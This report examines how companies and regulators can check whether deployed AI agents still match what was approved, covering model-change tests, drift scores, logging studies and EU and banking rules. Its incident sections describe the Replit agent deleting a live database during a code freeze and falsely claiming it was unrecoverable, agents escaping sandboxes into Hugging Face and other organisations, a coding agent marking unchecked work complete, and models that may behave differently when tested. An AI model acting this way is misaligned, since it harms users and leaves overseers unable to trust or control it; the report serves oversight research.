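The coding results were also misleading. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability. They were right, but a company whose software ran the code directly would still have had a broken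 product. A profile should measure both whether the agent can do the task and whether its output works in the company's systems.

The study's opinion survey test is a good model for profiles. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. To check that this wasn't chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. Answers differed between runs in only 2.8% of cases for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

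### Has the provider changed the model?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a more general test that doesn't need any answers to be right or wrong. An auditor sends the same prompts to a hosted model and a trusted copy, or to one service on two dates, and then calculates

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

Here S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, which the test measures by counting the positions where both have the same token. S(A, A) compares answers within the first sample, S(B, B) within the second, and S(A, B) across the two. If the same model produced both samples, answers should be about as similar across samples as within them, so D should be close to zero. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times to see how large D gets by chance.

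With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save money. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Later researchers looked for a test cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models for more than four months. They asked for one token and recorded the log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These values fluctuate, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent windows of 24 requests.

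The researchers had to set a very high threshold for flagging a change. Hourly checks over a combined 42.8 years of observation come to about 375,000 comparisons, so a 5% threshold would have caused almost 19,000 false alarms. They flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This left 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in openly released models. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details.

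The method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. But only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned the log probabilities it needs. Comparing adjacent windows could also miss a gradual change, so an auditor checking against the approved version should also keep a sample from the approval date.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need log probabilities. It searches for "border inputs", short prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, an unchanged model will sometimes give one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to its weights can break the tie, so that only one token appears. About 78% of the 131 services examined had at least one such prompt.

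In an earlier trial, the researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days, normally with five border inputs and three samples of each a day. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will return the same token in all three samples a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), so one odd day is weak evidence of a change. The researchers counted only shifts that lasted at least four days and found eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the host had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model.

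Both methods can detect a single step of extra training, but an auditor can't use them to tell whether the provider changed the model or its servers, or whether the change matters for refunds.

### Tests for a substituted model

A provider may also answer some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of the 24 services they checked, 11 did not match the advertised model's statistical patterns. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. These figures don't apply to official providers, and Zhang and colleagues stress that a difference in performance doesn't identify its cause. Passing a check once also doesn't show that a service will still use the same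 model next week.

Simple checks don't work well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that programs trained to recognise a model's writing were right about 50% of the time when telling original models from quantised ones, which is no better than guessing. Asking a model its name isn't much use either, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one.

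Partial substitution is harder to catch, because most answers still come from the right model and honest providers also differ in their settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to allow for these differences in settings. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. The test adjusts for a single temperature across the whole batch, since an honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. The threshold comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

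The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 set-ups. It had no power in the worst case, which involved an older version of the same model in ordinary use. Adapted versions of two older tests, including model equality testing, never detected 10% substitution when they had to allow for the same range of honest settings.

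This method requires a copy of the model, so customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT cannot use it. Unless the provider supplies some other proof, they can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones. Even a perfect result would cover only the model, but the shop's complaint is about the whole agent.

### Scores for a whole agent

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, propose five measures of whether an agent stays the same:

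- identifiability: whether repeated copies give the expected name and role;
- continuity: whether the agent remembers facts from earlier in a session, such as an ID number;
- consistency: whether it answers paraphrased questions in the same way;
- persistence: whether its description of itself and its goals stays similar from one session to the next;
- recovery: how far it returns to its original state after testers disturb and then correct it.

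These measures were tested on simulated agents built on GPT-4o mini, not on agents that a company had deployed. Under a strict matching rule, identifiability was zero in all five of the first experiments. The scores were also only loosely related to how well the agents planned. In one experiment, persistence was perfect with and without a memory retrieval system, but the agents planned worse with it. An agent's self-description may be stable while its work gets worse, so these measures can't replace tests of the approved task.

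The persistence formula can also lead auditors to miss gradual drift, because it divides the change between neighbouring sessions by the largest difference between any two sessions. An agent that drifted steadily in one direction over 11 sessions would score 0.9 out of 1, even if it ended up very far from where it started.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) presents the Agent Stability Index, which is designed for teams of agents and combines 12 measures into one number. The measures cover response consistency (30% of the total), tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%), and behavioural boundaries such as answer length, new kinds of error and how often people have to step in (20%). Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. The first 20 interactions are the baseline. After that, the index covers rolling windows of 50 interactions, and a score below 0.75 for three windows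 in a row signals drift.

Rath reports that drift cut task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. All the data came from 847 simulated workflows, although the paper's limitations section refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services". The simulation shows what drift could look like under Rath's assumptions, but it is not evidence of how often deployed agents drift.

The tool measures, which track which tools an agent picks, in what order, and with what arguments, would be useful in a profile. The combined score is much less useful. If every tool measure fell to zero while the others stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold, so no alarm would sound. As with Ferrario's combined score, each important measure needs its own trigger. Twenty interactions are also far too few for a baseline, since an agent that fails 14% of the time has about a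 5% chance of completing them without a failure.

### Did the agent change, or did its surroundings?

Suppose the agent refused 20% of refund requests in April and refuses 30% now. The model may have changed, or customers may be claiming refunds with a new trick they learned from an online video, in which case the agent is right to refuse them. Rerunning April's requests can help show which explanation is correct.

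The shop repeats the requests under April's conditions. It restores the agent's April memory, sets the clock back, and gives the agent the tool replies from April. A dummy payment tool keeps anyone from getting a second refund. The shop can then narrow down the cause by bringing back the current conditions one at a time.

| April's requests, rerun with | Refusals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
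| April's memory and tool replies | 30% | The model, its servers or the harness changed |
| April's memory and tool replies | 20% | Something outside those parts changed, so the shop continues with the rows below |
| Current memory, April's tool replies | 30% | The memory changed the agent's decisions |
| April's memory, current tools | 30% | A tool or its data changed |
| Current memory and current tools | 20% | Customers are sending different requests |

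About 290 runs in each sample would be enough to detect a difference this large. The real result may be less clear, for example 25%, because several things changed at once. The agent may also make a tool call that it didn't make in April, so there is no recorded reply to it. If the shop has deleted the customers' messages, as data protection law may require, it will need to invent similar ones.

Running the old agent on the new requests would also help. This is easy with an openly released model on the shop's own machines, but often impossible with a rented one, because the provider may have changed or retired it.

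A changed environment can still be a reason for a new review, as it was for Shajari's trading agent when prices began to swing more widely.

### When does a difference matter?

A statistically significant difference is one that chance would rarely produce, but it may be trivial. With 100,000 runs in each sample, a rise in the failure rate from 1.0% to 1.2% would be clearly significant, yet the shop might reasonably accept it. A single refund of €20,000 to the wrong person would be serious, even though one case could not show whether the failure rate had changed. Whether a change is material depends on the harm and the terms of the approval, so the trigger for a review needs a margin in practical units as well as a significance level.

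Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the agent is the same either. With 300 runs in each sample, a test has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. To claim that the agent still performs as approved, the shop should set a margin, say one percentage point, and check that the whole range of plausible increases falls below it. If that range runs from −0.5 to 1.8 points, the shop hasn't shown that the agent is still good enough, and it needs more runs.

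### Tests that the provider or the model can recognise

Once a test is public, developers can tune their systems to pass it, so a good score becomes weaker evidence of how the system behaves in other cases. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could go further by spotting known benchmark questions, sending those to the genuine model, and answering everything else with a cheaper one. A provider could also watch for customers who send the letter "x" every hour.

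The shop should therefore keep its test cases private and make them look like ordinary requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to avoid query patterns that a provider could detect. However, an adapted version of it was one of the two older tests that missed 10% substitution in the *API-TAIL* comparison, so a test that is hard to recognise may still be too weak. The shop can also replace some of its cases each month, as long as it keeps a fixed private set to compare current results with those from the approval date.

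The model may recognise a test without any help from the provider and behave differently. It might notice an implausible customer name, a clock set to April, or a payment tool that always answers instantly. If such clues make the model more careful, the test will understate its failure rate in real use. Comparing two test results doesn't fully solve this, because a newer model may be better at spotting tests. It could make fewer mistakes in the test set but more with real customers.

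The best check is to compare the agent's test results with its results on similar live cases that a person has reviewed. If the agent makes one mistake in 1,000 test refunds but 20 in 1,000 similar live ones, either the test set is too easy or the agent treats tests differently. To investigate further, the shop can add a few invented requests to the live queue, with realistic orders and a bank account the shop controls. The agent then handles them with its normal tools and memory, and nothing in the requests should reveal that they are tests.

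## How good are the records that deployed agents keep today?

A company can compare its agent's behaviour with what it approved only if the agent leaves usable records. Evidence on whether deployed agents do this is patchy. Researchers have scanned the code of open-source agents, studied one developer's sessions with a coding agent, and catalogued what companies publish about their products. A few companies have also described incidents in enough detail to show which records they had and how long it took anyone to read them.

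### What a code scan counts

Nian and colleagues scanned six prominent open-source agent projects with Agent Audit, a program they built. It reads code without running it and applies 57 rules for spotting risky patterns. The program reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% of all the findings concerned tools that accept whatever the model writes without checking it, which could let an attacker's text reach a command line or a database.

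Nian and colleagues call this a lower bound on the problem and don't claim to have measured auditability. They argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability, so projects that fail basic security checks are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit.

These security findings are only loosely connected to the quality of an agent's records. An agent that an attacker has tricked into running a harmful command may still log it accurately, and a project with no security findings may keep no log at all. Each finding is a warning about a piece of code, and only 134 of the 617 were in the program's highest confidence tier, so some of the others may be false alarms. The sample also has no commercial products, and it includes research software such as Generative Agents, which simulates the inhabitants of a small town. Dai and colleagues' audit of sixteen frameworks is more direct evidence,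 because they looked for a trustworthy log and found none.

### Can an auditor do without the logs?

Nian and colleagues tested a way to work out which agent wrote which part of a shared report, even if someone has pasted the text into an email and the logs are lost. While each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the probabilities of its next tokens according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later slide a window along the text, score how well each agent's pattern fits, and mark where the pattern changes.

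In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers stripped out all the agents' identifiers as a stress test, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, although the methods they compared it with managed at most 4%. The researchers also tried scrambling the boundaries between turns and redacting sensitive details, but they didn't test the method against someone deliberately trying to destroy the pattern.

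This is a modest backup for a lost log. The pattern has to be added while the model is writing, so a company can't add it after an incident, and a deployer that rents its model usually can't add it at all. The method can identify which agent wrote a text, but not what the agent did. A refund of €180, for example, leaves almost no prose to analyse, and the surviving text can't show whether the agent followed a policy. A provider could perhaps tie a text to a model version by giving each version its own key, but the experiments only distinguished between agents.

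### One developer's coding sessions

In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) studied records from ordinary work. They collected every transcript of the coding agent VS Code Copilot on the first author's workstation at Intel, covering 45 sessions between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes.

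The researchers then measured how often the agent handed back its work without checking it after its last edit. Checks included running the changed program, opening the page in a browser and compiling the code. A set of rules flagged 224 of the 893 episodes (25.1%) as unverified.

To find out how often the rules were wrong, the first author examined random samples. Of 30 episodes that the rules had flagged, 25 really were unverified, and so was one of 30 that the rules had cleared. The corrected estimate is therefore

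0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

or 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The correction matters, because the first version of the rules had put the figure at 42.1%. It had missed many of the informal ways in which the agent checked its work.

The agent also kept a to-do list. Of 322 items that it marked as complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the completion mark. An auditor therefore could not assume that "completed" in such a log means "tested".

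These figures describe one developer, one product and one kind of work. The first author did the original work, helped write the rules and judged the samples. The estimate could be off in either direction. The transcripts don't show tests that the developer ran outside the agent, which would make the agent's work look less checked than it was, but the rules detected only that a check had run, not whether it had passed. An unverified edit may also be good code. Khan and Kumar K S present the study as a pilot, which seems right.

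Some of their other results bear more directly on audit trails:

- Of 3,548 requested edits, 40 either failed or had no recorded completion. A log that records only requests would list them all as done.
- Strings that looked like passwords or access keys appeared in 1,326 records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. The agent often repeated them in its own messages.
- A tool that reloads only the first two megabytes or so of each transcript would miss 48% of the data, because a few long sessions hold much of it.
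- When one session used a file that another had written, the median gap between the two events was 8.8 days. An auditor who linked sessions only if one began within ten minutes of another's end would have found 6 of the 24 connected pairs.

The last result matters for tracing an action back to a version because an agent may act today on a file written last week under a different configuration. The auditor then needs the records of both sessions. Khan and Kumar K S's prototype stored a hash-chained summary of all 45 sessions in about 15 megabytes, a fifth the size of the originals, so storage space is a poor reason not to keep one.

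### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. The facts come from public documents and correspondence with the agents' developers. The table gives the results most relevant to an auditor.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
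| Summaries of reasoning, without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| Cryptographic signatures on the agent's web requests | 1 |

Users can see the traces in the first row, which may help them notice a mistake, but the Index doesn't show whether the traces are complete, how long they are kept or who could alter them. For many of the agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

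The only agent in the last row is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its signatures let a website confirm that a request came from that product, so the website can keep an independent record of the agent's visits. The signatures don't show that anyone approved the visit. Six other agents identify themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers, which makes such a record harder to keep.

The paper does not report whether developers announce version changes. Abraham and Bucknall's review of model providers is better evidence on versions, though it covers models rather than whole agents.

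The Index is nearly a year old, and it measures only what developers make public. A company may keep excellent logs without disclosing them. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The results are therefore good evidence of what a buyer or regulator could learn without asking the developer, but weak evidence of what records the developer could produce if asked.

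Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reached a similar result in *When Agents Act Unwatched* by reading 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces of the agent's actions. Only 17 were clear about the limits of the agent's authority, six about where someone could step in before a consequential action, and four about a check independent of the agent. One person did the main coding, and many of the papers had no reason to discuss approvals. Still, the gap between 37 and 17 is large, and information about the limits of authority matters more for connecting an action to permission.

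### The Replit deletion

Incidents test records because somebody has to use them to find out what happened. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing. It then wrote that the data could not be restored, but a rollback restored it.

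Lemkin was working with the agent daily and discovered the loss quickly. His public posts relied heavily on screenshots of the conversation, so outsiders could read the agent's explanation but not the database's log of commands. The agent's false statement about the rollback shows why such an explanation needs to be checked against a second source. The freeze was also only an instruction. Access permissions that excluded the live database would have prevented the deletion and recorded what the agent was allowed to do.

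### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report give the dates.

An OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In response to a second alert on 5 July, the company took the affected service offline and preserved its storage, but those leading the response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July.

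The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had detected the intrusion, in a statement quoted in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026). OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the intrusion the next day, nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after the first warning signs.

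OpenAI had plenty of material to reconstruct what the agents did, including their written reasoning and the messages they had left for one another. Its published timeline follows their steps from day to day, and it could also identify the two models involved. But many of the agents shared a single login credential, so a record of its use couldn't by itself identify which agent had used it.

The larger problem was that nothing was checking the records in time. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later ran the current version of the software on the stored reasoning and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

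### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 stored test runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, about three months earlier. The two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed anything.

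The stored transcripts showed which model was responsible for each incident, what it did and, from its written reasoning, whether it had considered that its target might be real. But nobody monitored the logs in real time, and Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

Anthropic's first search also missed an incident, even though the company had complete transcripts and a strong reason to search them. The search relied on an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic found those in August, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, and discovered in them a fourth incident from January, about seven months earlier. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in September.

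The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned other organisations that the records a victim needs may belong to the party that caused the harm, and that this party may not check them until something external prompts a review. Hugging Face had a second source of evidence in its own monitoring, but the organisations that Anthropic contacted had to learn of the intrusions from Anthropic, whose models were responsible.

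These cases probably give too favourable a picture of records in general. Both companies build their own models, store full transcripts of their tests and employ people who can analyse them, while a company that rents a model has much less data and expertise. If an agent causes harm and leaves no record, nobody may ever trace the harm to an agent, and the case would then be missing from a list like this one.

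### Has anyone tested the link to an approval?

In both the studies and the incidents, records of what an agent did are fairly common, but evidence that someone authorised the action, checked the result or read the log in time is much rarer.

None of these sources directly tests whether an auditor can trace a deployed agent's action to the approved version. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited any deployed system. Khan and Kumar K S looked for checks on the agent's work, not approvals of the agent, and the Index doesn't cover individual actions.

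The closest real example is Anthropic's incidents, in which the documented configuration differed from the running one for months, though they concerned tests and not a product that a customer had approved. Anthropic told each model in its instructions that it had no internet access, and both the company and its testing partner believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An auditor who read only the written description of the tests would have concluded that they were isolated. It took the transcripts of what the models did to show otherwise.

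A direct study would not be hard to design. Researchers could take 200 payments from the bank records of companies that use agents and try to trace each one to a configuration, and from there to an approval that covered the payment and was signed before it. They would also need to make a few unapproved changes in a test copy of each agent and check whether the company's records show them. If all 200 payments could be traced, the researchers could be 95% confident that the records fail for fewer than about 1.5% of payments like these.

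## How do regulators obtain and review the evidence?

A company usually has to answer a regulator, though it can refuse researchers who want to trace 200 of its payments. Bank supervisors have reviewed models on site for years. Authorities under the EU AI Act will have comparable powers over high-risk systems, but most of the record-keeping duties those powers rely on don't start until December 2027.

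### What the AI Act makes companies keep

In the earlier recruitment example, the provider is a vendor that sells an agent for ranking job applicants, and the deployer is a retailer that uses it. The table shows what evidence an authority could get about that agent and what the articles leave unresolved.

| Article | Who | Duty or power | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | The fields, for most systems |
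| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Logs that somebody else controls |
| 21 | Provider | On a reasoned request, hand over documents that demonstrate compliance and give access to the logs it controls | How to connect the documents to the logs |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Whether to log its own changes |
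| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Whether to separate the data by version |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Whether to identify the configuration involved |
| 74 | Authority | See the documentation and the training and test data, and the source code if other checks fall short | How to inspect a model on another company's servers |

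The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging over their lifetime. According to Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, the logs must help people spot situations that could lead to a risk or a substantial modification, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer.

*Article 12 record keeping* lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The fields are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A log could contain all four and still not show which version of the software made the match.

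Annex IV of the Act requires the vendor to state in its technical documentation the system's version, how it relates to earlier versions and what has changed over its life. But no article requires log entries to refer to that version. An authority could therefore receive flawless documentation and complete logs but have no proof that they describe the same agent.

The authority might reply that a log that doesn't record versions still breaches Article 12, because nobody could use it to identify a substantial modification. That seems right, and the draft European logging standard supports it by defining traceability in terms of the version placed on the market. But no authority can use this argument in a case about a recruitment agent until the logging duty applies.

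*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says that companies typically log model versions already, but argues that their records lack the human side of the work, such as who delegated a task and whether anyone exercised oversight. The retailer would need those records if its manager claimed to have checked every ranking personally.

The retention periods for documentation and logs also differ. The vendor has to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the agent goes on the market, but six months may be enough for the logs. Suppose the agent rejects an applicant in January and she complains in September. The authority can still read the documentation of the system the vendor assessed, but the retailer may have deleted the record of what the agent did. However, the Act requires the retention period for logs to suit the system's purpose, so an authority could argue that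 recruitment logs should be kept for at least as long as applicants have to bring a claim.

Articles 19, 21 and 26 cover only logs that the vendor or the retailer controls. The company that supplies the underlying model is normally neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment agent, so the vendor should secure access to that company's records in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

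Article 73 requires the vendor to investigate after a serious incident, which can include a breach of equal-treatment law. Until the vendor has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the vendor rents the model, the supplier might make such an alteration the next day without knowing about the incident. The vendor should therefore save the configuration, the agent's memory and the tool replies at once, and ask the supplier to keep the model available.

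Authorities can also collect evidence themselves. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance lets inspectors make unannounced inspections and obtain products under a cover identity. Article 74 of the AI Act lets them use both powers remotely. An inspector could sign up for the agent as an ordinary customer, submit invented CVs and compare the rankings with the vendor's test report. The vendor couldn't easily give the inspector a better version without knowing which customer was the inspector.

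### How bank supervisors review models

If a bank uses a high-risk system to provide financial services, for example to score borrowers, the authority under Article 74 will normally be the bank's financial supervisor. These supervisors already review banks' models. They ask for the bank's inventory of models and pick a few that could do serious damage. For each one, they read the file, which should contain the model's purpose, its tests, a report by validators who didn't build it, the approval and the later changes. They also question the staff and write up any problems they find, which the bank then has to fix.

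IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a toolkit for reviewing AI on 25 May 2026, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). The toolkit includes examination questions, indicators for monitoring firms' use of AI and an extract that inspectors can take on site, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit*.

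Guidance for the firms themselves differs a lot between countries. The table compares four sets of guidance. Its dates come from the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management and AI use*, Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). OSFI supervises Canada's banks and insurers, MAS is Singapore's central bank, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions.

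| Authority | Status | Covers agents? |
|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies | Issued 17 April 2026; not enforceable | No |
| OSFI | Published 11 September 2025; takes effect 1 May 2027 | Not by name, but it covers AI models, including autonomous ones |
| MAS | Issued 7 October 2026; oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027, life-cycle controls from 7 October 2028 | Yes |
| FSB | Final report 15 October 2026; voluntary | Yes |

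In the United States, the usual reference for fifteen years was SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter on managing the risks of models. Many articles about AI governance still cite it, but three agencies, including the OCC, replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and tells banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. Supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the booklet on models from the examiners' handbook and announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

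Therefore, if an American examiner finds that a bank's payment agent ran on an unapproved model for a month, the examiner can't base a criticism on this guidance. The examiner would have to show that the bank's controls were unsafe or broke a law.

Some of its ideas would suit agents anyway. It says that validation should generally come before first use, and that a bank that can't wait should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. It also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. An examiner can look for signs of this in the bank's records. For example, if the validators approved all 40 changes to an agent without comment, they probably didn't challenge them effectively.

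Canada's OSFI comes closest to asking for an authorising baseline. For every model with more than negligible risk, the inventory must include the version, the date it went live, the reviewer, the approver, the approved uses, the limitations and the model's dependencies. A review should follow a change to the algorithm, parameters or supporting operational components, a significant change in the data, or a breach of a performance threshold. For an agent, the supporting components would presumably include the harness and its tools.

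The institution has to define which modifications are material, and its monitoring should cover version updates in outside software that the model depends on. It is reasonable to let the institution set the criteria, since OSFI can't know every system. But a bank saves work whenever it classes a change as minor, so a supervisor should read a sample of the minor changes as well as the material ones. The inventory describes models, not individual actions, so a bank could keep it up to date and still not know which version made a payment last July.

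The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has gone further than the US agencies by including agents in its guidelines. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS expects institutions to manage risks proportionately across the AI life cycle, including risks from third parties. The draft guidelines would have required accurate inventories and an assessment of each use's materiality, according to Plenitude Consulting's *MAS Publishes Consultation Paper on AI Risk Management* (2025).

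MAS may provide more detail on agents. It plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Fintech News Singapore also describes a framework called SAFR, which sets out a possible way to authorise an agent's actions, involve a person and record consequential decisions. A record made when a decision is taken could provide the link to individual actions that an inventory lacks.

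The FSB (2026) published 12 proposed practices for comment on 10 June and stressed that it did not intend them as an international standard. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the draft suggests that firms give each agent its own identifier. For financial transactions, it suggests that they consider requiring human approval above a threshold, restricting direct access to payment systems and keeping an audit trail. The final version added material on agents and documentation, among other topics.

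The draft also suggested that firms may need to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison is helpful for access rights but misleading for identity, because an employee number belongs to the same person for years, while an agent can keep its identifier after the firm has replaced its model, instructions and tools. The firm therefore needs a configuration fingerprint as well.

The draft says it is preferable for firms to set performance thresholds in advance, but that this "might be harder" for agentic AI. In its response to the consultation, MSP Advisory also objects to this concession, which it considers a weakness. For consequential actions it is one, because a bank can set a threshold for wrong payments even if it can't set a single threshold for everything an agent does.

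### Reviewing 9,000 refunds

Suppose that in autumn 2027 a Canadian supervisor reviews a bank's agent that refunds disputed card fees. The agent issued 9,000 refunds over 90 days.

The supervisor picks refunds from the bank's payment ledger, because a sample from the agent's own log would miss any refund not recorded there. If 60 refunds chosen at random all have sound records, the supervisor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 9,000 refunds have faulty records.

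A random sample can easily miss a short episode, though. If an unapproved configuration ran for two days and paid 200 of the 9,000 refunds, a random sample of 60 would miss all 200 about a quarter of the time ((1 − 200/9,000)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.26). The supervisor should also review the largest refunds and those from the days around each recorded change.

The supervisor should also ask for records of attempts that a control blocked, because a list of completed transactions would leave them out. DIGIT describes a case study from the FSB's report in which a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

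The supervisor picks a refund and watches the bank's staff find the configuration behind it. If the bank has two weeks to prepare a file, it may contain only what staff could piece together afterwards. The staff should produce the fingerprint from the action record and the full list of components it represents, so that the supervisor can recalculate the hash.

A program can compare all 9,000 fingerprints with the approved ones in seconds, so regulators don't need to sample for this check. They can save sampling for checks that require a person's judgement or a record from outside the bank.

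**Matching the evidence to the approval.** The supervisor makes the same checks as the auditor in the earlier refund example. The bank's inventory may list only the current version, so to check a July refund, the supervisor needs the entry as it stood in July. At this stage, the supervisor should also read some of the changes that the bank classed as minor.

Suppose 200 refunds from 11 and 12 August have a configuration fingerprint that isn't in the change register, and the bank says an engineer briefly tried a new model on live customers. The supervisor should confirm this in the log of the system that installs new releases. The bank then reruns its test cases on that configuration, if the model is still available, and checks the 200 refunds against the fees customers had paid.

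The missing entry is a failing even if every refund was correct. If some were wrong, the bank also has to repay customers and find out whether the approved configuration makes the same mistakes.

The supervisor can check the bank's log against records kept by other companies. The payment processor's list shows whether the log is missing any refunds. The model supplier's bills are also useful because they usually break down usage by model. If the bank says it stopped using a model in June but the supplier charged for two million tokens from it in August, something was still calling the old model. The supervisor should get both records directly from the companies that wrote them, since the bank could edit its copies.

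A bill covers a whole account over a period, so it can reveal a contradiction but can't identify the refund responsible. To find that refund, the supervisor would need the supplier's records of individual requests. The bank's contract should require the supplier to keep those records long enough for the supervisor to obtain them.

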